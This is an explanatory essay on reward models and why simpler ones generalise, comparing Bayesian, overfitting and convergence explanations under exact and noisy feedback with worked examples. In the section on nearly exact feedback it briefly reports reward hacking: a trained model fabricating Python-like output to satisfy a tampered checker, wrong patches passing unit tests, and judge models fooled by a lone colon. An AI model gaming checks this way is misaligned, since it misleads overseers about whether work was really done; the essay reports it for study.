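# Why simpler learned reward models generalise: three explanations tested on noisy and exact feedback

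## Reward models, exact feedback and three reasons to prefer the simpler model

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to an output, such as a language model's answer, or to a state, such as the position of a robot arm. Developers use the scores to train or select behaviour in tasks where nobody can write a satisfactory scoring rule by hand. Most reward models for language systems are trained on comparisons. A labeller marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model until its scores agree with the marks. The model must then score answers that no labeller has seen. A common view in statistics and the philosophy of science is that a simpler model will do this better than a complex one that fits the same comparisons equally well. There are at least three explanations for this, and they are hard to tell apart on ordinary, noisy data.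 They can be distinguished when the labels contain no noise, and automatic checkers now come close to providing such labels.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose that a reward model learn what the user wants while a policy, the system that produces the behaviour, learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. This is useful where judging an outcome is easier than producing it, which they assume is true of many tasks but not all (a yes-or-no question is as hard to judge as to answer). It also frees the user from judging every attempt, since a policy may need millions. But the policy then learns mostly from scores on attempts the user never saw, so their hopes for the approach depend on the reward model generalising correctly.

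### From comparisons to scores

A typical reward model is a language model with one extra layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, describes one built on a 72-billion-parameter model and fitted to pairs labelled by people. To connect scores with labels, developers usually adopt the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If s(a) and s(b) are the scores of two answers, then

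P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

This formula turns a reward model into a preference predictor, which gives the probability that one output is preferred to another. Training then minimises the logistic loss, which for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the label the labeller gave. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

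Suppose a reward model scores answer a at 1.5 and answer b at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers a is 0.73. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the labeller chooses a and 1.31 if the labeller chooses b. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap, the probability and the loss unchanged, because the formula contains only the difference between the scores. Doubling both scores widens the gap to 2 and raises the probability to 0.88, although the ranking stays the same.

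Comparisons therefore determine a reward model's scores at best up to an added constant. When every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. This does no harm for many purposes. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that picking the best of several answers only requires putting them in the right order.

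They also point out that the data are sparse. In the public contests that rank chatbots, people have compared 130 systems more than 1.7 million times, so each system's score rests on thousands of matches. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. No method could estimate a separate score for every answer from so little data, and such scores would be useless for new answers anyway. The reward model has to work from features that answers share, and many different functions of those features will agree with all the labels. Simplicity matters here because the function that training arrives at determines how the model scores everything else.

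### Exact, noisy and systematically wrong labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, formally define preference data as deterministic when the label on each pair records which answer has the higher true reward, and random when the label still depends on chance once the rewards are fixed. Here, the deterministic case is called exact feedback. The same pair always gets the same label, determined by the labeller's own score. In noisy feedback, the labels vary at random around what that score implies. If the noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula, pairs with close scores are mislabelled often and pairs with very different scores rarely. When Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels this way, 33.6% differed from their exact counterparts.

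Labels from a group of annotators can be noisy even when no individual is careless. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each annotator compares two answers deterministically, using the true scores plus a personal bias. The randomness comes from not knowing which annotator will make the comparison.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, given the true reward, it does not depend on the question or the answer, and systematic if it does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of each: two reasonable annotators may disagree about a pair, and a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Collecting more labels averages out the disagreement but not the bias towards confidence, which recurs in every batch.

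Exact feedback can therefore be consistently wrong. A labeller who always picks the longer answer gives the same labels every time, but those labels are wrong whenever the shorter answer is better. Setting noise to zero removes random errors from the labels but leaves systematic errors like this one.

Exact feedback also removes some information. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while unlimited comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise also reveal how far apart they are. In the example above, a labeller who picks option a 73% of the time shows that the gap is 1, and one who picks it 88% of the time shows that the gap is 2, but an exact labeller picks it every time in both cases. The result requires noise of exactly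 this form and many comparisons of each pair, so it doesn't justify adding noise to real data. Exact labels fall outside the Bradley–Terry model because no finite gap gives a probability of one, and fitting the model to them pushes the scores ever further apart. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites many proofs that the standard fitting method recovers the true scores, but those proofs assume that the data follow the model.

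### Where nearly exact feedback comes from

Much of the current training of reasoning models uses programs to label answers. An answer checker compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference. Unit tests run code on prepared inputs and check the outputs. A fixed language model, run without random sampling, can also act as a judge. Except when tests are flaky, the same submission gets the same verdict each time. Developers often use the verdict directly as the reward, but they can also use it to build preference pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a developer can take a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem as the chosen and rejected responses, then fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model for code trained with the same loss on pairs of candidate solutions.

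These labellers are nearly noise-free, but they still make repeatable mistakes about particular kinds of answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these mistakes. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer (precision of at least 0.99) but reject between 7% and 14% of correct ones on average, mostly because of format and notation. Unit tests tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed. Judge models can be made to approve a response consisting of a single colon. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematics checkers, adds that a checker's measured accuracy depends on its configuration, which papers almost never report.

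Simulated labellers give the purest exact feedback. Researchers treat a large reward model's scores as the truth (the gold reward) and use them to label pairs of answers, then train a smaller model, the proxy, on those pairs. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to label 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score and breaking exact ties at random. With this method, researchers can give the same pairs exact labels in one run and noisy labels in the next, and check the results against the gold scores. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies the idea to code, starting with unit tests and adding random errors at chosen rates.

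Egashira and colleagues showed how much it matters whether a checker's errors are random or systematic. They trained language models on sums of decimal numbers with a checker they had tampered with. When the checker flipped verdicts at random, at moderate rates, learning slowed but reached about the same final level, since random errors gave the policy no pattern to exploit. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learnt to write Python-like code and make up its output. Its share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with an unaltered checker. Gupta and Joshi find the same difference across their survey, but add that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a penalty holds the policy near its starting point.

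### Four kinds of new case

"Does better on new cases" can mean several things, and a reward model may pass on one and fail on another.

The mildest test of generalisation uses fresh pairs from the same source, with the same prompts, the same model writing the answers and the same labeller. Classical learning theory gives its guarantees for this situation, and ordinary held-out accuracy measures it. New prompts are a harder test, because pairs that share a prompt resemble one another. The 300,000 comparisons of Aouad and colleagues cover only 1,000 prompts, and the number of prompts may be the better measure of how much training data the reward model has for scoring answers to a new one. They test on 128 prompts kept out of training.

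Outputs of a policy trained against the reward model are even harder to score correctly, because training pushes the policy towards outputs that the model overrates. Past some point, the proxy reward can rise while the gold reward falls, which is called over-optimisation. Even without this training, stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi report that a model-based checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator and 17% of those from a strong one.

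Finally, in a changed environment, the same actions have different consequences, as when a robot trained in simulation moves to a real workshop. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons of behaviour in one environment leave the reward undetermined for any step that cannot occur there. If that step is possible in another environment, its score depends on the learning method's inductive biases, not on the data.

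### What "simpler" can mean

Writers on reward models use the word in at least five senses:

- Fewer parameters, that is, fewer adjustable numbers in the model.
- A class of lower capacity, where capacity is the number of different labellings the class can fit. It is a property of the class, and a single fitted model has none.
- Smaller weights or scores, which penalties on size encourage during training.
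- A shorter description in some fixed language.
- Fewer inputs, so that the score depends on fewer features of the output or state.

Different measures of simplicity often agree, but not always. A score of the form sin(wx), where x is a single measured quantity, has only one parameter, w. But adjusting w can produce any pattern of positive and negative scores on a suitably chosen set of points, however large, so this class of models has unlimited capacity. Dividing every score by ten makes a reward model "simpler" by size without changing any ranking. A table that lists an arbitrary score for every possible word count has only one input but needs a very long description, whereas the two-input rule "correct, and polite about it" needs only a short one.

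The claim that simpler reward models generalise better can be tested only once we specify what "simpler" means and which kind of new case we have in mind. In *Ockham's Razor*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober (2026) discusses a similar problem in the dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what others see. One account explains all the experiments with a single, rather elaborate ability, while the other needs a different simple trick for each experiment, so either side can claim to be more economical.

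### Three explanations and a way to separate them

The Bayesian explanation is that a simpler hypothesis is more probable. Sober traces one version to Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who in 1921 proposed giving simpler equations a higher probability before any data come in, now called an Occam prior. With this prior, if two reward models fit the labels equally well, the simpler one remains more probable. Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. A straight line, for example, is a parabola with zero curvature, and a special case cannot be more probable than the general one. Another version needs no prior bias towards simple classes. A flexible class spreads its probability over many possible sets of labels, which leaves less for the set that is actually observed.

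According to the overfitting explanation, a complex model fits accidents of the sample. A flexible enough model can match every label, including those due to chance, and fitting those makes its later predictions worse. Hirotugu Akaike made this idea precise in 1973 with an estimate of predictive accuracy that weighs a model's fit against its number of adjustable parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives overfitting as the reason most developers train on their comparisons only once. The philosopher Kevin Kelly has objected that such arguments depend on noise in the data.

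Kelly's own proposal, the convergence explanation, is that starting with the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data reaches the truth with the fewest retractions in the worst case, whatever the truth is. It does not claim that the simple hypothesis is likely to be true. Suppose an investigator must announce how many features a labeller cares about while further comparisons keep arriving. An investigator who starts from the smallest number consistent with the labels, and raises it only when a comparison forces the change, never has to lower it. Announcing three features when the labels so far show one risks having to lower the number and then perhaps raise it again.

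The cases that follow test each explanation by setting the noise to zero, seeing whether it still gives a reason to prefer the simpler reward model, and then checking whether the simpler model does better. The Bayesian reason should survive, because a handful of exact labels still leaves many reward models that agree with all of them, and a prior still ranks those models. However, it is only as good as the prior. The usual overfitting reason should disappear, because no label is then an accident. Any part of it that remains must come from chance in which pairs the labeller saw. The convergence reason does not depend on noise, so it is unaffected, but it concerns changes of mind over a whole inquiry and may not imply anything about how well the current reward model will score new answers.

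Unseen cases remain a problem even without noise. Aouad and colleagues prove the same upper limit on what a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons whether the labels are exact or noisy, because the reward of an answer that appears in no comparison is unknown either way. Their proof gives every answer an independent reward, so neither a simple nor a complex model has a pattern to find. Real rewards do have patterns, but it would take a calculation or an experiment to determine whether the simpler model finds them when every label is exact. Ideally, it would keep the pairs and the class of models fixed and change only the noise.

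## The Bayesian explanation, computed on eight items and four comparisons

The version of the Bayesian explanation that needs no prior bias towards simple classes depends on the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a class of models gives to the data, averaged over the prior within the class. For a class H with members h and data D,

P(D | H) = Σ P(D | h) P(h | H),

where the sum runs over every member of the class and P(h | H) is the probability of that member before the data. Rasmussen and Ghahramani (2000), in *Occam's Razor*, offer a helpful way to read this formula. Pick a member of the class at random from the prior and let it generate data. The marginal likelihood is the chance that it generates exactly the data observed.

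These chances must add up to one over all the data sets that could have occurred, so a flexible class has less probability left for each. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two classes after seeing the data equal their odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. If both classes start out equally probable and both fit the data, the one that could have produced fewer other data sets usually ends up more probable, without any added penalty for complexity.

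MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, shows the size of the effect with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" produces it, but so does a cubic formula that computes each number from the one before and gives −19.9 and 1043.8 as the next two. MacKay lets the first number and the added step of an arithmetic progression each be any whole number from −50 to 50, so the marginal likelihood of the class of progressions, the probability it gives this sequence, is 1/101², or about 0.0001. The cubic class has three fractions to set as well as the first number, and very few settings produce the sequence, so its marginal likelihood is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². If the two classes start with equal odds, the sequence shifts the odds to about forty million to one in favour of the progression, although both rules fit perfectly and the numbers contain no noise.

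MacKay also writes the marginal likelihood as the likelihood of the class's best-fitting member times what he calls the Occam factor, which is roughly the fraction of the class's prior range that remains plausible after seeing the data. A class usually loses more of its range if it has many freely adjustable parameters or needs fine tuning to fit.

However, whether extra parameters are penalised depends on the prior. Rasmussen and Ghahramani fitted sums of sine and cosine waves to 24 noisy points from a step function. When their prior allowed waves of every frequency the same size, the marginal likelihood peaked at about six frequencies and then fell. When the prior made higher-frequency waves smaller, adding more of them did not lower the marginal likelihood once the model was flexible enough, and the predictions hardly changed. The marginal likelihood instead penalised priors that favoured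 jagged functions. So this explanation gives no general reason to prefer a reward model with fewer parameters.

### Six reward models against 40,320 rankings

A small case makes it possible to work out every probability by hand. Take eight items, each with three yes-or-no features, so that 100 is the item with only feature 1. A labeller compares each item with its opposite, and the item with feature 1 always wins:

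- 111 beats 000
- 110 beats 001
- 101 beats 010
- 100 beats 011

The simple class contains six reward models. Each scores an item by a single feature, counted either for or against the item. The flexible class contains all 40,320 strict rankings of the eight items, each equally likely.

With exact labels, a hypothesis has likelihood 1 if it predicts every label and 0 otherwise. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is therefore the prior restricted to the hypotheses that predict every label, rescaled so that their probabilities add up to one. Any preference among these hypotheses was already in the prior.

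In the simple class, only "feature 1 is good" predicts all four labels, so the marginal likelihood is 1/6. In the flexible class, each comparison is equally likely to go either way and the four pairs share no items, so the marginal likelihood is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. Of the rankings in this class, 2,520 are consistent with all four labels. The ratio of the simple class's marginal likelihood to the flexible class's is 8 to 3. If the two classes start with equal probability, their posterior probabilities are 8/11 for the simple class and 3/11 for the flexible class.

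The best member of each class fits perfectly, so the whole difference comes from the Occam factor. The ratio is less than three, even though the flexible class has 6,720 times as many members, because four comparisons have only sixteen possible outcomes. The flexible class gives all sixteen the same probability, while the simple class divides its probability among six of them.

The labeller never compared 100 with 000. If feature 1 is what counts, 100 wins for certain. The flexible class also leans towards 100, because 100 won its comparison and 000 lost. Of the six ways to order the four items in those two comparisons consistently with the labels, only one puts 000 above 100, so the class gives 100 a probability of 5/6. MacKay notes that an ideal Bayesian does not choose between classes but averages their predictions:

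(8/11 × 1) + (3/11 × 5/6) = 21/22, or about 0.955.

### The same comparisons with noise

Now suppose that each label has an independent 20% chance of being flipped, and that the same four labels appear for the same pairs. "Feature 1 is good" now gives the labels a probability of 0.8⁴, or 0.4096. The other five reward models are no longer ruled out. "Feature 1 is bad" would need four flips, with a probability of 0.0016, and each of the other four would need two, with a probability of 0.0256. The average over the six is 0.0856. The flexible class still gives 1/16, or 0.0625, because a comparison that was equally likely to go either way remains so after random flips. The advantage of the simple class therefore shrinks from a factor of 2.67 to 1.37.

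| Chance of a flip | Simple class | Flexible class | Ratio | Probability that 100 truly ranks above 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1667 | 0.0625 | 2.67 | 0.955 |
| 10% | 0.1148 | 0.0625 | 1.84 | 0.902 |
| 20% | 0.0856 | 0.0625 | 1.37 | 0.814 |
| 50% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 1.00 | 0.500 |

(The last column starts from equal odds and counts a tie as one half.)

The Bayesian preference for simplicity holds even without noise, and in this case noise weakens it by making the simple class's predictions less sharp. If the labeller repeated each comparison many times, the flips would average out and the ratio would return towards 8 to 3.

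Exact labels can also count more heavily against the simple class than noisy ones. In ten of the sixteen possible outcomes, no single feature explains all four labels, so exact feedback rules out the simple class. With 20% flips, eight of those ten outcomes each still have a probability of 0.0544 under the simple class, only a little below the flexible class's 0.0625. The investigator would then learn almost nothing about which class to prefer.

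### Whether neural networks have an Occam prior

The eight-item case used a hand-written prior. Most practical reward models are neural networks, and their developers do not write down a prior over reward functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for a prior in the networks themselves. Setting a network's weights at random produces some functions more often than others, and those frequencies form a prior over functions.

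They studied networks that take seven binary digits and return a single binary digit. There are 128 possible inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. They sampled the weights of a ten-layer network 100 million times and measured each function's complexity, K, by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the two effects nearly cancelled, and the network was about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one, whereas a function picked uniformly at random would almost always be complex.

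Earlier work had found similar biases but could not vary them much, so something else about the networks might have made them generalise. Mingard and colleagues used a type of network in which a wider spread of initial weights weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained one version with a strong preference and one with a weak preference until each fitted the exact labels on 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested both on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance.

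The weakly biased network made far more errors than the strongly biased one on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex targets. The weakly biased network still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this did not offset the growing number of complex functions. Every training label was correct, so the difference cannot have come from one network fitting more label noise than the other.

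Mingard and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training behaves like Bayesian inference. They combined the measured prior with an estimate of how often functions of each complexity would fit the labels, and used this to predict the complexity of the functions that gradient descent, the usual training method, would find. The predictions matched the main pattern across targets and training sets of different sizes. Small image datasets gave similar results. On 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 photographs, widening the spread of the initial weights made test accuracy worse. When 25% or 50% of the digit labels were corrupted, the strongly biased networks lost part of their advantage. The eight-item case also loses its advantage with noise, but Mingard and colleagues treat corrupted labels as a more complex target, not as noise around a simple one.

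Several things limit what this implies for reward models. The networks were classifiers, and the test inputs came from the same source as the training inputs. The researchers could not calculate the likelihoods for the images, so they argued from the resemblance to the small case. Widening the initial weights also changes where training begins, so the experiment does not fully isolate the prior. They could weaken the bias but not strengthen it much, and they warn that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to learn. They also say that they are explaining why large networks generalise at all, not how to improve one that already works. A developer choosing between two decent reward models faces the problem of improvement. A prior that favours simple functions may also favour a simple shortcut, such as length, over what the labeller cares about.

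Wilson (2025) similarly argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that, more generally, developers should use a flexible class of models with a mild preference for simple ones, instead of ruling complex ones out. In his demonstration, a 15th-degree polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher terms matched or outperformed both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial on three problems, whatever the amount of data. Mingard and colleagues found something similar when they limited the complexity of the functions their learners could use. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity hardly affected the strongly biased network, while the random learner's error kept growing.

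Wilson supports the argument with a standard bound. Suppose that n examples are drawn independently, and that P(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

error on new examples ≤ error in training + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With equal odds on the two classes, "feature 1 is good" has a prior probability of 1/12, while any particular ranking has 1/80,640. If each fits 400 independently drawn exact comparisons perfectly, the bound limits the error of the first to 8.3% and that of the second to 13.4%, at 95% confidence. With only four comparisons, the limit for "feature 1 is good" would be 83%, which is too loose to be useful. The bound holds without noise and even if the prior is wrong, though a poorly chosen prior makes it looser. It applies only to new comparisons from the same source, and not to the outputs of a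 policy trained against the reward model.

### Is the preference for simplicity justified or assumed?

Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, objects that the Bayesian argument is circular. If we already know that the truth is simple, we don't need Occam's razor, and if we don't know this, it is unclear why we should favour simple hypotheses. In his view, giving the simple and the complex class equal probability does not help. A complex theory can be true in more ways, so each of those ways starts with less probability than each way the simple theory could be true. Bayes' theorem only carries this bias into the conclusion.

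The eight-item case supports his claim. "Feature 1 is good" started with a probability of 1/12, and each ranking started with 1/80,640. If all 40,326 hypotheses start with the same probability instead, the exact labels leave one simple reward model and 2,520 rankings, so the odds are 2,520 to 1 against the simple class. Changing only the prior in this way lowers the probability that 100 beats 000 from 0.955 to 0.833.

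MacKay replies that inference is impossible without assumptions and that his are even-handed, since he gives the simple and complex classes the same probability. The simple class gains its advantage because each class must divide a fixed amount of probability among the possible outcomes. He also argues that the details of the prior within each class change the size of this advantage but not its direction. Treating all 40,326 hypotheses alike is not neutral either, because it sets the starting odds at 6,720 to 1 against the labeller's preferences depending on a single feature.

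Kelly seems right that the preference comes from the prior, since exact labels cannot rank hypotheses that fit them all. MacKay is right that once two classes have comparable prior probabilities, the flexible one is penalised for its flexibility. But should a class of six hypotheses get as much prior probability as a class of 40,320? For reward models, the answer depends partly on evidence. The simple class deserves a substantial share if labellers' preferences often depend on a few features, and experience with other labellers could show whether they do.

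A related difficulty is that description length depends on the language used. MacKay points out that a description of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, so choosing a language amounts to choosing a prior. In the eight-item case, we can replace feature 1 with a new feature, "has an odd number of the original features", and keep features 2 and 3. Each item still has its own three-digit code, and each comparison is still between opposites. But the old feature 1, which explained the labels, is now "has an odd number of the new features", and no single new feature explains them. In the original language, the labels favoured the one-feature class by 8 to 3. In the new language, that class has a marginal likelihood of zero, while the flexible class still has 1/16.

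The lengths of a description in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. With enough data, this difference should stop mattering. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that it can be arbitrarily large, and that what counts as a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. With only four comparisons, the difference can determine the result. Mingard and colleagues offer a partial solution, because a network's design fixes its prior and researchers can measure that prior. They would still need an experiment to find out whether it suits a particular labeller's preferences.

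### Why exact choices do not settle the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann also show that favouring simplicity can fail even with unlimited exact data. They consider an observer who wants to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. That behaviour depends on both what the person wants and their "planner", which is how they turn those wants into actions, including all their biases. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so the data are complete and free of noise.

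Even then, every possible reward function is compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is not very surprising, because nothing has yet been assumed about planners. The usual remedy would be to prefer the simplest combination of planner and reward, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes both. But they prove that three degenerate combinations are always among the simplest:

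- A reward of zero for everything, with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed behaviour.
- A reward of one for whatever the person actually does and zero for anything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward.
- The negative of that reward, with a planner that always takes the lowest.

The proof starts from the simplest combination of planner and reward that reproduces the behaviour. A short program can apply the planner to the reward to recover the behaviour, and a few more instructions turn the behaviour into any of the three degenerate combinations. Each degenerate combination is therefore at most a small fixed amount longer than the simplest one, provided that the language can express these steps briefly.

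They also prove that reversing both parts of any combination makes it at most slightly longer. If a person wants R and pursues it in a certain way, an almost equally simple account says the person wants −R and pursues it in the opposite way. They argue that the combination people would recognise as reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must describe human biases in great detail. This is only a conjecture, but the reversal result does not depend on it. An observer who chose the reversed account and maximised −R would do the worst possible thing by the person's standards.

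The eight-item labeller can be described in similar ways. She may value feature 1 and mark the better item, dislike feature 1 and mark the worse item, or have no preference and mark items with feature 1 out of habit. All three accounts predict that she will choose 100 over 000, so the 21/22 calculated earlier still holds as a prediction of her label. They also make the same prediction for every other comparison in which only one item has feature 1, so exact labels on these comparisons cannot distinguish them. But a policy trained on the reward would seek feature 1 under the first account, avoid it under the second, and have no reason to do either under the third.

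The earlier calculations avoided this problem by fixing the planner in advance. They assumed that the labeller marks the higher-scoring item, either always or 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model similarly gives the higher-scoring item the higher probability of winning. Under this assumption, a single exact label rules out "feature 1 is bad". The evidence for the assumption has to come from elsewhere. For instance, the developer asked labellers to mark the better answer, and they had no reason to do the opposite.

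This is a reasonable basis for getting the sign right, but the assumption also attributes every regular pattern in the labels to the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call it too strong because human errors are often systematic. If a labeller marks longer answers as better out of habit, a reward model fitted under this assumption will assign value to length, and exact labels will only make it more certain. A simplicity prior cannot correct this, because the description "wants long answers" is no longer than "wants good answers but marks long ones".

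## The overfitting explanation when every label is correct

Unlike the Bayesian explanation, the overfitting explanation needs no prior favouring simplicity, and it does not assume that labellers' preferences tend to be simple. But it depends on chance in the training data, and exact feedback removes chance from the labels.

### How noise penalises extra parameters

Forster and Sober, in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories...* (1994), explain Akaike's version of the argument to philosophers. Akaike estimates the predictive accuracy of a class of curves as the log-likelihood of its best-fitting member minus the number of adjustable parameters. Under certain conditions this estimate is unbiased, as Sober notes, meaning that it is right on average. It lets researchers use data to help choose what form of curve to fit. On the traditional view, data cannot settle that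 choice, so it depends on prior probabilities, simplicity or background theory.

Suppose a labeller gives numerical ratings to 100 answers, with random errors of variance 1, and a model of the right form fits k weights to them by least squares. Its average squared error will be about 1 − k/100 on those ratings and about 1 + k/100 on fresh ratings of the same answers. Going from 10 weights to 50 therefore lowers the training error from 0.9 to 0.5 but raises the error on fresh ratings from 1.1 to 1.5. The difference between the two errors is proportional to the variance of the noise. If the ratings are exact, both errors are zero for any number of weights up to 100, so this calculation gives no reason to penalise extra weights.

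### Kelly's objection

One of Kelly's three complaints about overfitting arguments is that they concern accurate prediction and not finding the true theory, since they would still favour a simple model if we knew that the truth was complex. Suppose we know that the labeller cares about politeness, but so little that it adds only 0.0025 to the variance of the ratings. Estimating a weight for politeness from 100 noisy ratings adds about 0.01 to the expected squared error, so the model that ignores politeness predicts better, although we know it is false. This complaint matters less for reward models than for scientific theories, because developers mostly want good scores. But the simpler model would mislead anyone who used it to learn what the labeller values.

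Kelly also objects that a prediction can go badly wrong when someone acts on it, because the action may change the distribution that the data came from. Training a policy against a reward model may change it in this way. Akaike's estimate applies to new data from the original distribution, so it gives no assurance about the trained policy's outputs.

Finally, he objects that these arguments work "only in statistical settings", whereas Ockham's razor seems just as compelling in deterministic ones. The rating example supports him, because with exact ratings, estimating the weight on politeness adds no error and the simpler model loses its advantage. However, label noise is only one source of overfitting. Even when every label is exact, a model can fit accidents in the choice of pairs, or make errors because its class does not contain the labeller's rule.

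### Accidents in the choice of pairs

Suppose a labeller always prefers the item with feature 1, and that items also vary in 100 irrelevant features. As in the eight-item case, she compares each item with its opposite, so every feature belongs to exactly one item in each pair. The features are otherwise assigned by coin tosses. An irrelevant feature has a one-in-two chance of belonging to the preferred item in each pair, and a one-in-sixteen chance of doing so in all of the first four pairs. With 100 such features, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one matches all four labels. A reward model that relies on that feature fits these labels but is wrong on about half of new pairs, even though the labeller made no mistakes.

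After ten comparisons, the chance that at least one of 100 irrelevant features still fits has fallen to 9%. With 10,000 irrelevant features, it would still be over 99.9%. The risk of overfitting depends on how many hypotheses the learner considers and how many comparisons it has seen.

Mohri, in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, turns this reasoning into a general bound. Suppose a hypothesis disagrees with the labeller on more than a fraction ε of pairs. The chance that it agrees with her on m pairs drawn independently is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−mε). If the class H contains |H| hypotheses, the chance that any hypothesis this bad fits all the labels is at most |H| times as large. Setting that chance to δ and solving for ε gives the result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all m labels satisfies

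error on new pairs ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If no hypothesis fits every label, we need a different bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

error on new pairs ≤ error in training + √[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m].

With 1,000 training pairs and a class of about a million hypotheses (2²⁰), we can be 95% confident that a hypothesis that fits every exact label has an error of at most 1.7% on new pairs. In the general case, at the same confidence, the error on new pairs can exceed the training error by up to 9.4 percentage points.

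| Size of the class | Largest error if every label fits | Largest gap in the general case |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| 2²⁰ | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| 2⁴⁰ | 3.1% | 12.5% |

Exact labels therefore make the guarantee much stronger, but it still depends on the size of the class. Mohri presents this dependence as a form of Occam's razor, and interprets the base-2 logarithm of |H| as the number of bits needed to represent the class. Lowering the limit to 1% for the million hypotheses would take 1,686 pairs in the exact case and 87,760 in the general case.

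These figures are upper limits, and real errors may be far smaller. The difference between the two columns reflects more than noise, because the general bound covers every reason a hypothesis might not fit. The sharper bound applies to any hypothesis that fits all the labels, noisy or not. But if chance flips 10% of the labels, the probability that any of a million hypotheses fits all 1,000 is less than one in 10³⁹. Exact labels make a perfect fit possible in a small class, provided the class contains the labeller's rule. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, calls this condition a very strong assumption.

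For infinite classes, capacity replaces the number of hypotheses. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases the class can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg explains that a class has this type of guarantee, whatever the source of the data, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. He also stresses that the guarantee is relative to the class, so the result will be close to the best the class can offer, which may be poor.

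Part of the overfitting explanation therefore still holds when the labels are exact. This refutes Kelly only if "statistical" refers to the labels alone, because the pairs in these calculations are still drawn at random and the bounds depend on that. The bounds no longer apply when a developer picks the pairs by hand or a policy under training produces them. Kelly's own examples have no sampling distribution, and an effect that contradicts the simple theory can appear arbitrarily late.

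The way a developer designs and selects models can also lead to overfitting to chance patterns in the data. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* argues that balancing simplicity against fit can mislead researchers who design their models after looking at the data, or who consider a great many models without an independent reason for each. Someone who trains hundreds of reward models and keeps the one that scores best on a small validation set takes the same risk, even if every validation label is exact.

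### When the class leaves out the labeller's rule

Ngo (2011), in *Inconsistent Hypothesis Model and the Uniform Convergence Theorem*, lists two reasons why a class may contain no hypothesis that fits the labels. Noise may give the same case different labels, or the class may not contain the rule that generated the labels. *PAC Learning*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, uses deterministic labels throughout and includes the general bound only because the class may not contain that rule.

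Suppose the labeller in the eight-item case prefers whichever item has more features. In the four comparisons between opposites, 111 beats 000, 110 beats 001, 101 beats 010 and 011 beats 100. The rule "feature 1 is good" gets three of these right, as does the same rule for feature 2 or feature 3, and no one-feature model does better. If the four pairs come up equally often, the best one-feature model therefore mispredicts 25% of her labels. It would have the same accuracy if she cared about only one feature and flipped a quarter of her labels at random.

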